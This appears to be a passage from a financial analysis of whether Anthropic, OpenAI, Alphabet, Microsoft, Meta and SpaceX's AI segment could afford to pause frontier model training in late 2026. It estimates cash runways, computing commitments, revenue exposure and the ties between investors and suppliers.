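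The older accounts separate the two more clearly. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, which covers a quarter a year earlier, shows that the segment containing Office and LinkedIn brought in 43% of revenue and 54% of operating income, while the cloud segment brought in 40% of revenue and 35% of operating income. Office was the more profitable business, so its customers' loyalty matters most.

AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that Microsoft wants its own MAI models to come close to each leading model within three to six months of its release, and to cost far less to train. Its customers can also choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. AlphaSense also reports Microsoft's claim that Copilot Fusion, part of its AI assistant, matches the quality of the leading models at up to 77% lower cost. Microsoft has an interest in making this claim, and Fusion came second or third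 on the coding test that its CEO, Satya Nadella, cited. A customer with an unusually hard problem might still notice a difference in quality.

If Microsoft paused alone, Office could keep using other companies' best models. Microsoft would lose bargaining power with those suppliers and some of the distinctiveness that Nadella wants, but probably few Office customers in the first six months. It would face a greater risk if the suppliers sold their agents directly to its customers.

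Office revenue also depends on how many people customers employ, because Microsoft sells most of Office as a subscription for each worker. A company whose agents do more of the work may employ fewer people. Microsoft would then lose subscriptions whether the agents were its own or a rival's, so better models would not solve the problem. AlphaSense reports that the number of business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Office, rose by only 5% while revenue from them rose by 17%, so revenue per subscription rose by roughly 11%. Microsoft has begun to charge for usage as well, and a coordinated pause would give it more time to change how it charges.

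Azure still has more demand than it can supply, so Microsoft could probably replace some of the customers it lost. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that revenue from Windows and devices, part of the Devices and Consumer segment, fell by 22%. That segment suffered from a weak PC market, and a leading model would have done little to help.

### Meta

Advertising made up 98% of Meta's revenue. The figures in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) show that its apps also earned all of its operating profit and covered the loss at Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Although Meta has the least varied income of the three companies, the evidence suggests that it does not have the most to fear from a better rival model, because its advertising depends on a different kind of AI.

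When someone opens Instagram, Meta's system picks a set of possible advertisements, predicts how likely that person is to respond to each one, and combines the prediction with the advertiser's bid. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for a click and the system predicts a 1% chance of getting it, while another bids $1 with a predicted chance of 3%. Showing the first ad is worth 2 cents on average and showing the second is worth 3 cents, so the second wins. Meta earns more when the predictions improve. It trains the system on records of what billions of people watched, clicked on and bought, and the system does not need to write essays or code.

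Meta can improve its advertising without training a more capable general-purpose model. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that a better recommendation model had produced about 5% more purchases and other responses to advertisements on Instagram, and 3% more on Facebook. This work could continue during a pause in frontier training. Regulators could accidentally stop it if they defined the pause by how much compute a company uses, since recommendation models can also be very large.

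The third-quarter results are good evidence that Meta's main business can grow without a leading model. Advertising revenue rose by 26%, as Meta showed 10% more advertisements at 14% higher prices. Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder, which Meta launched that quarter, as "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026), and it came too late to account for much of a year's growth.

Meta's longer-term risk is that people could spend less time in its apps because they prefer having an assistant find products for them to scrolling past advertisements. There was little sign of this by September 2026, when an average of 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps each day, 3% more than a year earlier. Meta's profits would probably withstand a six-month pause, but the pause would put at risk its attempt to make its assistant the one people use. That attempt hasn't yet earned much.

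### How small a loss would be enough

These companies are so large that a small percentage of their profit would be a heavy loss for a lab. Suppose Anthropic paused alone and, like the hypothetical lab, lost a tenth of a year's sales. At its third-quarter rate, that is $6.8 billion of revenue. If half of that would have been profit, Anthropic would be $3.4 billion worse off. The same loss would be 2.7% of yearly operating income for Google Services, 3.1% for Meta's apps, and 1.9% for Microsoft as a whole.

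Google could reach that point without losing many users. Search brings in about $250 billion a year at its current rate. Losing 2% of that would cost Google about $5 billion, most of it profit, because Google saves very little when someone searches elsewhere. It is uncertain whether a six-month lag would drive away that much business, because many people search out of habit and Google pays Apple and others to make it their default search engine.

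The claim that large companies have as much to lose is quite plausible in dollars, at least for Alphabet, but much weaker relative to what each company earns. Alphabet would still make well over $100 billion a year after losing $3.4 billion. For Anthropic, the same loss is about three and a half times its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

### What growing profits can prove

A sceptic can point out that the AI boom has not hurt these companies so far. In the third quarter, operating income rose from a year earlier by 30% at Alphabet, 21% at Microsoft and, excluding the legal charge, 11% at Meta. ChatGPT had been available for almost four years by then, and a fatal competitor would probably have done more damage in that time.

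The 30% increase in Alphabet's operating income is poor evidence that Search is safe. Cloud supplied about 80% of the increase. Outside Cloud, operating income rose from $27.6 billion to $29.5 billion, but a European fine of $3.5 billion had reduced the earlier figure. Excluding that fine and a $1.0 billion charge for two newer ones, which Rijo found in the latest filing, profit outside Cloud was slightly lower than a year before. Rising spending on AI research could explain the whole decline, so it doesn't prove that Search is in trouble.

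Alphabet also kept training throughout the boom, so its profits can't show what would have happened if it had stopped. Meta is better evidence, since its advertising grew quickly before it had a frontier model, but its experience is a poor guide to Search because people don't use Instagram to get questions answered.

Profits can also hold up for years before a new technology reduces them. American newspapers earned a record of about $49 billion from advertising in 2005, more than a decade after the first popular web browser appeared. By 2010 that had fallen to about $26 billion, partly because of the recession. A company's current profits are therefore weak evidence that it could pause for several years without losing much. They are better evidence for a six-month pause, because even the newspapers took years to lose half their advertising revenue, and a company that saw its customers leaving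 could start training again.

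## How long each developer could pay its bills

To see how long a developer could afford a pause, start with its runway in months:

runway = money on hand ÷ monthly net outflow

Net outflow is everything the company pays suppliers, staff, lenders and equipment makers, minus what customers pay it. A lab that has $60 billion, pays out $7 billion a month and takes in $3 billion a month can last 15 months. If a company takes in more from customers than it pays out, its runway is unlimited for as long as that continues.

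A pause affects each part of the formula. Customer payments stop growing or start to fall. The lab saves money on any training it can stop paying for, but it still owes payments on contracts it signed years earlier. Its cash is unchanged on the first day, but some promised financing may become harder to get. For example, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion in further financing, but this depends partly on revenue targets (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

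### What the accounts show

The amounts below are in billions of dollars. Those for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from their annual results for 2025, so they are older than the others, and the cash flow and capital expenditure cover a full year. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Developer and date | Liquid funds | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure | Debt | Future spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
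| Alphabet, 31 December 2025 | 126.8 | 73.3 | 91.4 | 46.5 | 175–185 of capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
| Microsoft, 30 June 2025 | 94.6 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 43.2 | — |
| Meta, 31 December 2025 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 72.2 | 58.7 | 115–135 of capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
| SpaceX, 30 September 2026 | 51.3 (cash only) | — | several times its third-quarter operating profit | — | — |
| Anthropic, 30 September 2026 | 131.9 | about 3.4 (first half of 2026) | 0.5 (first half of 2026) | at least 6.2 | 900.9 committed, up to 2045 |
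| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | not published | not published | not published | not published | about 600 on compute by 2030 (a target from February 2026) |

Anthropic had more liquid funds before its listing than Alphabet had at the end of 2025, but Alphabet's advantage is its monthly cash flow. Its operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, enough to pay for all its data centres with $73.3 billion left over.

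Alphabet has since planned to spend most of that surplus. Its planned capital expenditure for 2026 was about twice what it spent in 2025 and more than all the cash its operations brought in that year. Microsoft's free cash flow fell from $25.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the fourth as it bought more chips and buildings. These companies have chosen to run down their surpluses and could build less next year, but they would still have to pay for what they had already ordered.

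SpaceX's cash has grown by less than the money it raised. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, shows $24.7 billion of cash at the end of 2025 and $51.3 billion nine months later. During those months, it raised $75 billion by listing its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If SpaceX received all of that money, it no longer holds roughly $48 billion as cash. It may have used some of this to repay debt or buy securities it could sell again, so the $48 billion may not all be spending.

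### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The company could also borrow $14.8 billion under an unused credit line. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a total of $146.6 billion, which includes the credit line.

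The listing then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News. Some of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares, as Anthropic had disclosed in its *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic itself was selling 801 million new shares, out of a total that EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put at 825 million a few days earlier. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before costs, giving it more than $200 billion in all. EconoTimes also mentions a separate $26 billion placement of shares.

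Anthropic was not using up this money in the autumn of 2026. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which Rijo notes were non-cash. Sacra puts the cash from its operations at $6.6 billion over the first nine months of the year, so on those figures Anthropic could have kept paying its bills indefinitely.

The commitments could change that. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages $5.9 billion a month in the first year and $9.8 billion a month over the next 39 months. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill in the third quarter was $3.3 billion a month.

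Anthropic would need revenue of about $136 billion a year, twice its third-quarter rate, to cover $9.8 billion a month as well as its other costs. Sacra estimates that its annual revenue rate had already reached $80 billion by the end of October. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments (quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

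This schedule excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely computing payments, an estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). By comparison, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September, according to Sacra.

Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing so that it could still pay if growth turned out near the 10th percentile of what it expects, EconoTimes reports. That is a sensible precaution against slow growth, but a long unilateral pause could bring no growth.

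Anthropic's low capital expenditure can also be misleading. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Alphabet buys many of its data centres and can decide each year how many more to build, whereas Anthropic mostly rents. Renting takes less money at the start, but Anthropic has already committed to much of its 2029 spending.

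### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI's recent figures come from journalists who spoke to investors or saw documents meant for them. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on a person familiar with the matter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Dina also notes that OpenAI counts only its share of some sales through partners, while Anthropic counts the full amount, so Anthropic's lead in revenue looks larger than it is.

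The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Journal. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so the adjusted loss is a better guide to how long the company's cash will last. It is still a rough guide, because a company can pay for computing before or after it records the cost.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much money it has left, but its fundraising and losses allow a rough estimate. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company closed a $122 billion funding round in early 2026. Amazon had made $35 billion of its contribution conditional, which leaves $87 billion. After three quarters of losses of about $10 billion each, OpenAI would have had roughly $60 billion at the end of September. This estimate could easily be $30 billion or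 $40 billion too low, because Amazon may have paid since and OpenAI began the year with some money.

OpenAI was also raising more money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that price, it could raise another $60 billion by selling about 5% of the company. How long OpenAI could pay its bills therefore depends at least as much on investors' opinion of it as on the cash it has.

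### What a pause would save

Research is the largest cost at both labs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion (56%) on research and development, according to Stan, citing the Financial Times. Its operating loss that year was $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Without the research and development spending, that loss would have been about $2 billion.

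Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 57% of its total costs, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as spending on computing, but Anthropic's entire computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, based on Sacra's figures. The $9.7 billion must therefore include salaries and other research costs. If the $2.4 billion was all spent on computing, about $6.5 billion of the computing bill, or 38% of total costs, went to research and other uses.

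(Zinner puts that whole computing bill at 55% of first-half revenue. The 48% that Huxiu reported fits the second quarter alone. At 55%, Anthropic would need average sales of about $163 billion a year to cover its commitments over ten years, rather than $187 billion.)

A standalone lab could apparently stop losing money during a pause if it ended all research and kept its customers, because subscriptions would cover its remaining costs. If research still made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, it cost about $11.7 billion, slightly more than the company's adjusted loss.

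But a pause in frontier training would stop only part of that research. The lab would still pay its scientists, because it would need them when training resumed and rivals would hire them if it let them go. Safety research would continue and might grow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released models. A pause would therefore save the lab little money if it allowed those experiments. Banning experiments aimed at a stronger model would save much more, but would also harm the lab's later progress more.

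The lab would then have to hand back the chips it had been using for training, rent them to someone else or use them to serve customers.

A developer can hand back chips it rents on short contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. During a pause, it could let the short contracts expire and move that work to chips it already pays for under the long ones. That could save as much as $1.7 billion a month, about a third of its monthly spending. But many of the short contracts might not expire within a six-week pause.

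The long contracts are harder to get out of. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so late delivery would help a paused lab by postponing payments. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its total costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so its savings from a pause would depend heavily on how flexible Microsoft was willing to be.

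A lab that pauses alone while its rivals are short of capacity should find it easy to rent out its chips, as SpaceX does. If the lab itself rents the chips, it would need the owner's permission to sublet them, and it would be helping competitors train the models they use to win its customers. In a coordinated pause, several labs would have spare chips at once and there would be far fewer renters, so rents would fall. A lab would therefore get the best price for its idle chips when it pauses alone, which is also when a pause hurts its sales most.

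Serving customers is probably the best use of the chips. A lab with plenty of them could raise usage limits, answer faster or sell its existing models at lower prices. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts, as Dina notes, although OpenAI also released new models and pushed into agents at the same time. Lower prices might keep some customers who would otherwise leave for a better model, but they would also reduce revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway. Anthropic estimates that price reductions cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

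The savings are therefore small in the first weeks and grow as short contracts end, but they matter less as the long contracts deliver more capacity. By the second year, Anthropic's commitments would rise by another $3.9 billion a month, more than twice the most it could save by dropping its short-term computing contracts.

### Whether money was behind the calls for a slowdown

Because a pause can save a lab money, financial trouble may have motivated the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Labs that could no longer afford to compete would have wanted their rivals to stop spending too. The huge commitments and OpenAI's losses make this explanation seem plausible.

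Public evidence does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI was trying to escape its bills. At the end of that month, Anthropic had $131.9 billion and was bringing in more cash than it spent. It also kept signing contracts for more computing, and its total commitments rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between two filings in November. A company trying to escape its bills would be unlikely to take on more of them. OpenAI was losing far more, but its revenue had just grown by almost 50% in one quarter and investors were still willing to buy its shares.

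The milder suspicion that a slowdown's financial benefits influenced the labs' executives is harder to dismiss. Both labs need sales to catch up with the spending they have promised, and a slowdown that applied to every developer would give them time for that without losing customers. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much cash it has, so outsiders can't rule out that this influenced its executives. But even if the labs' accounts show that they would benefit from a slowdown, that doesn't establish a motive, because the executives could still believe what they said about the danger.

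Critics argue that a slowdown could strengthen the leading labs just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). Part of the reason is how long a new developer's cash would last. Suppose one has $2 billion, no customers and costs of $100 million a month, so it can operate for 20 months. If a six-month freeze stops it from training a better model, it will have 14 months left and be as far behind as before. The leaders can spend those six months selling the models they already have.

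How much a freeze favours the leaders depends on its terms. If every developer has to stop training models better than its own best one, the ranking stays the same, and the critics are largely right. If the limit is instead the capability of the best model in the world, smaller developers can keep training until they reach it. The leaders would lose their advantage during the freeze, and customers would have more suppliers. The leaders also wouldn't all gain equally. If a freeze held everyone's revenue steady, Alphabet could sustain it much more easily than a leader that was still losing $3.6 billion a month.

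### Three cases

The calculations below illustrate how long Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet could pay their bills, and are not forecasts. They cover three cases, in which revenue stays at its third-quarter level, falls steadily by 25% over a year, or falls by 50% over a year. After a fall, revenue stays at the lower level. In all three cases, none of the companies raises new money, and Anthropic and OpenAI pay their computing commitments in full.

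Anthropic starts with $200 billion, not counting its credit line and the $26 billion placement. Its revenue is $5.7 billion a month. Each month it pays $5.9 billion for committed computing in the first year and $9.8 billion in the second, plus $1.6 billion for everything else. It buys no other computing, because chips it had used for training now serve customers.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI starts with $60 billion. It takes in $3.3 billion a month and pays out $7.0 billion. In the first year, savings on training cancel out the growth in its computing bills. In the second year, its payments rise by half, about as fast as Anthropic's.

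In this scenario, Alphabet starts with the $127 billion in liquid funds it held at the end of 2025. Before any lost sales, its operations bring in as much cash as they did that year. It spends $180 billion a year on capital projects, the middle of its plan for 2026, and suspends dividends and share buybacks. Only Google Cloud's revenue, $10.2 billion a month, falls by a quarter or a half, because Cloud is the part of Alphabet that sells AI to businesses as the labs do. Alphabet's costs don't fall with those sales, which is harsher than real life. In a second version, Alphabet cuts capital spending by a third, to $120 billion a year, which is still more than it spent in 2025.

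| Illustration, $ billion | Money at the start | Monthly revenue that could fall | Monthly net outflow if revenue holds, first year | Monthly net outflow if revenue holds, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 200 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 60 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Alphabet, building as planned | 127 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Alphabet, building a third less | 127 | 10.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 |

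If Anthropic paused frontier training for six months and its revenue fell at a rate of a quarter a year, sales would end the pause 12.5% below their starting level and average 6.25% below it over the six months. The company would lose $2.1 billion in revenue. Six months of its ordinary outflow would add $11 billion, for a total of about $13 billion.

The next table shows how much money each company would use up during the pause, and its runway if the pause never ended. A minus sign means the company would end the pause with more money than it started with.

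| Illustration, $ billion used up | Revenue | Six weeks | Six months | Two years | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | holds | 3 | 11 | 90 | 43 months |
| Anthropic | falls by a quarter | 3 | 13 | 116 | 36 months |
| Anthropic | falls by half | 3 | 15 | 141 | 31 months |
| OpenAI | holds | 6 | 22 | 130 | 14 months |
| OpenAI | falls by a quarter | 6 | 23 | 145 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | falls by half | 6 | 25 | 160 | 13 months |
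| Alphabet, building as planned | holds | 2 | 8 | 31 | over 8 years |
| Alphabet, building as planned | Cloud falls by a quarter | 2 | 11 | 77 | 37 months |
| Alphabet, building as planned | Cloud falls by half | 2 | 15 | 123 | 25 months |
| Alphabet, building a third less | holds | −6 | −22 | −89 | no limit |
| Alphabet, building a third less | Cloud falls by a quarter | −5 | −19 | −43 | no limit |
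| Alphabet, building a third less | Cloud falls by half | −5 | −15 | 3 | over 9 years |

These sums differ from the cost of pausing because they include losses that would have happened anyway. OpenAI, for example, was already losing about $5 billion every six weeks. The sums also leave out sales lost to customers who stay away after training restarts, which made up half of the lost sales in the hypothetical lab's six-month pause.

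All three developers could pay their bills through a six-week pause with little trouble. Even at the fastest rate of decline, they would lose very little revenue because it would have barely started to fall. They could also get through a six-month pause, though OpenAI would use up around two-fifths of the money it is assumed to have.

In every case, OpenAI would run out of cash before a two-year pause ended unless it raised more. Its loss is so large that halving its revenue would make its cash run out less than two months sooner. Its cash balance and spending matter far more. With $100 billion instead of $60 billion, it would last between 17 and 20 months. With $60 billion and a further $2 billion a month saved on research, it would last about 20 months if revenue held steady.

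Anthropic could pay its bills for two years even if its revenue halved, and would have $59 billion left. By then its bills would exceed its income by $8.5 billion a month, so the $59 billion would last another seven months. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic would earn interest on its cash and might be able to drop some of its commitments. It can leave the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If its revenue held at Sacra's October estimate instead of the third-quarter level, it would use up $24 billion less cash over the two years.

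Alphabet could pay its bills for less time than Anthropic if Cloud's revenue halved and Alphabet kept building as planned. However, its management would be unlikely to keep spending $180 billion a year on data centres while cloud customers were leaving. If it cut that spending by a third, Alphabet could pay its bills for more than nine years, even with Cloud's revenue halved. Losses at Search would matter more than anything assumed here about Cloud. If Search also lost a tenth of its revenue over the first year and never recovered it, Alphabet would be another $38 billion worse off after two years, but the spending cut would save much more than that.

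Alphabet is therefore safe because it can still cut spending it has not committed to. Anthropic has more money in the bank than Alphabet had at the end of 2025, but it is already contractually committed to much of its future spending.

None of these companies could wait until its money ran out to raise more, because long before then suppliers would ask for payment in advance, lenders would withdraw their offers and employees would look for other jobs. If each lab wanted to keep enough cash in reserve to last a year, OpenAI would have to find new money within about two months of starting a pause, even if its revenue held. Anthropic could wait 19 months if its revenue halved, and about two and a half years if its revenue held.

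## How investments and computing contracts tie the two groups together

Nearly a third of the money Anthropic has committed to computing will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all own shares in Anthropic. A pause at Anthropic would therefore affect companies it competes with. If Google paused instead, its customers might move to Anthropic, which Google partly owns.

### Who owns and supplies whom

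AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing, counting each at the maximum the buyer might spend. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the total and Anthropic for $672 billion. Oracle and Microsoft are the largest suppliers, with about $300 billion each.

| Supplier and customer | Supplier's stake in the customer | Computing the customer has agreed to buy | How the customer can leave |
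|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | limited to 14.99%, worth at most about $125 billion | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon and Anthropic | limited to 12%, valued by Amazon at $238.7 billion | at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | size not disclosed | at least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
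| Microsoft and OpenAI | about 27% in October 2025, probably less now | $250 billion | not disclosed |
| Oracle and OpenAI | no known large stake | about $300 billion | not disclosed |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | no known large stake | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| SpaceX and Google | no known large stake | about $30 billion by June 2029 | 90 days' notice, from 2027 |

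Alphabet does not publish the value of its Anthropic shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated that all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies equal about 31% of its yearly revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so the Anthropic stake cannot be worth more than that. Even published values are rough. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes, which can convert into shares, at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day.

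Google has been a shareholder in SpaceX since 2015, when it and the investment firm Fidelity paid $1 billion for just under 10%. Google now also rents from SpaceX.

### If Anthropic paused

The three cloud companies would lose little revenue at first. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google averages $16.5 billion a year, so if Anthropic used only $12 billion of computing in a year, it would still owe Google the other $4.5 billion. Amazon's contract also requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall. But as Zinner points out, the contracts don't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

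Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also cope if Anthropic stopped paying them. Cape Fear Advisors puts a year of Anthropic's minimum payments at 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Some smaller suppliers could not cope with the loss. Akamai, which runs a network that speeds up websites, has a contract worth 39% of its revenue. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, a year of Anthropic's payments would be about 23 times its current revenue.

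A pause would affect the large suppliers mainly as shareholders. If Anthropic's shares fell by 5.5%, the milder of the two falls considered earlier, Amazon would lose about $13 billion on paper and Alphabet up to $7 billion. If the shares halved, Amazon would lose about $119 billion and Alphabet up to $62 billion. Swings like these already affect Alphabet's net income, which fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2026 after an investment loss of $8.6 billion.

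Google would also gain customers as Anthropic's competitor. Anthropic might lose $3.4 billion of profit in a six-month unilateral pause, and even if Google won all of it, that might not cover Google's paper loss in the milder case. But profit from new customers can continue for years and a share price can recover, so it is unclear whether Google would welcome a pause at Anthropic.

### Whether the investors could press Anthropic to resume

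Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no voting rights except where the law requires them. The three companies have more influence through money they have promised but not yet paid.

Google can defer part of its promised $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The targets are secret, but they apply to sales over the previous twelve months, so a short pause would lower that total only gradually. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its sales then stopped growing, it would still take in about $62 billion in the twelve months to March 2027, because the weak early months of 2026 would no longer count. Anthropic could still miss the targets if they assume very fast growth.

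Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as new computing capacity arrives. These payments do not depend on Anthropic's sales, so Anthropic could probably still draw them during a pause. Amazon is partly protected because it can recover $6.2 billion of old loans, when they fall due, by holding back money it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to let Anthropic defer its chip rent by paying with notes, up to a total of $42 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter and collects later. It charges 9% a year normally and 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Rent of $1 billion deferred for two years would grow to $1.19 billion at the lower rate and $1.29 billion at the higher one. That is expensive,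 but a lab with falling sales might find it hard to borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Broadcom has a strong reason to be patient with Anthropic. According to a post by Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion in debt owed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying its lease, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also help by taking back capacity that Anthropic was not using. Google is so short of computing that it rents chips from SpaceX, an arrangement it described as bridge capacity for Gemini's business customers, according to The Next Web. It could use Anthropic's idle chips immediately and might forgive some of the minimum Anthropic owes in return. In a coordinated pause, Google would have idle chips of its own and much less reason to do so.

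### If OpenAI paused

The effect on OpenAI's suppliers and investors is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published its contracts. AIStockWire marks $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in contracts, so OpenAI's terms may be easier or harder than Anthropic's.

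Oracle would be the most exposed to a pause among OpenAI's big suppliers. All of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI stopped training and asked to delay a site, Oracle would still owe its lenders. Oracle would therefore have good reason to press OpenAI to continue training, or at least to hold it to the contract.

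Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving its customers in 2025. This gives Microsoft more influence, since OpenAI could hardly operate without its cooperation. But Microsoft also has less need to use that influence, because demand for Azure exceeds supply and Microsoft could rent out much of any capacity that OpenAI gave up.

A pause could temporarily raise Microsoft's reported profit. Microsoft includes a share of OpenAI's losses in its results, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. If OpenAI spent less on training, Microsoft's share of those losses would shrink. But Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could lose far more value than Microsoft gained in reported profit. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in November, even a fifth of the company would be worth $250 billion.

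### If a diversified company paused its own models

A company that stops training its own models can recover some of the cost by selling its rivals' models, renting out its chips or owning its rivals' shares. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta differ a good deal in how much they could recover this way.

| | Selling rivals' models | Renting out chips | Owning rivals' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | sells Claude through Google Cloud | large cloud business, short of capacity | Anthropic and SpaceX |
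| Microsoft | sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and uses them in Office | large cloud business, short of capacity | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | no large cloud business to sell them through | possible, but it would have to find tenants | no known large stake in a leading rival |

A cloud company usually earns less from selling a rival's model than from selling its own. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Gemini and Google spends $40 serving them, so Google earns $60. The customer then switches to Claude but keeps buying through Google Cloud. Google passes $80 to Anthropic and keeps $20. Anthropic also pays Google $40 to run the model, and Google makes a $10 profit on that. Google now earns $30, half as much as before. If the customer had moved to a rival's cloud, Google would have earned nothing.

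These numbers are invented, and even the $10 may be too high. When Anthropic is spending less than its minimum, Google would receive the $40 anyway, so the extra work brings in no extra rent.

Microsoft is well placed to sell rivals' models because its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets it use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. But the agreement would provide new models for Office only while OpenAI was still training them.

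If a pause left Alphabet with idle chips, it could quickly use them for the Gemini customers it now serves from SpaceX's data centres. It could then end its contract with SpaceX, saving $920 million a month. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, so a pause that began in December 2026 would bring no saving until spring 2027.

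Meta could use idle chips to improve its advertising system. By AIStockWire's count, it has also signed contracts to rent $65.2 billion of computing from others, and it might let some of those lapse if the terms allow. Meta could also rent out chips, even though it has no cloud sales force. SpaceX had almost no cloud business in early 2026 and found two customers within a few weeks.

Owning shares in a rival can partly offset a company's losses from a unilateral pause, because the rival gains the customers that the paused company loses. If Google paused and Anthropic's shares rose by 5% as a result, Alphabet's stake would gain up to $6 billion. That is slightly more than the $5 billion a year Alphabet would lose if its search revenue fell by 2%. But Alphabet would have to sell shares to spend the gain. In a coordinated pause, its rivals' shares would probably fall along with its own.

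Microsoft is probably the best protected of the three if it pauses alone, with Alphabet close behind. Meta would recover least, although its advertising profits depend less on a leading model. A coordinated pause would remove much of Microsoft's and Alphabet's advantage over Meta.

### xAI and its tenants

SpaceX's AI segment, which it calls Super Intelligence, includes xAI's Grok models, the social network X, the coding tool Cursor and the data centres that SpaceX rents to other developers. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the segment's third-quarter revenue rose to $7.56 billion from $813 million a year earlier. Advertising brought in $538 million of that revenue.

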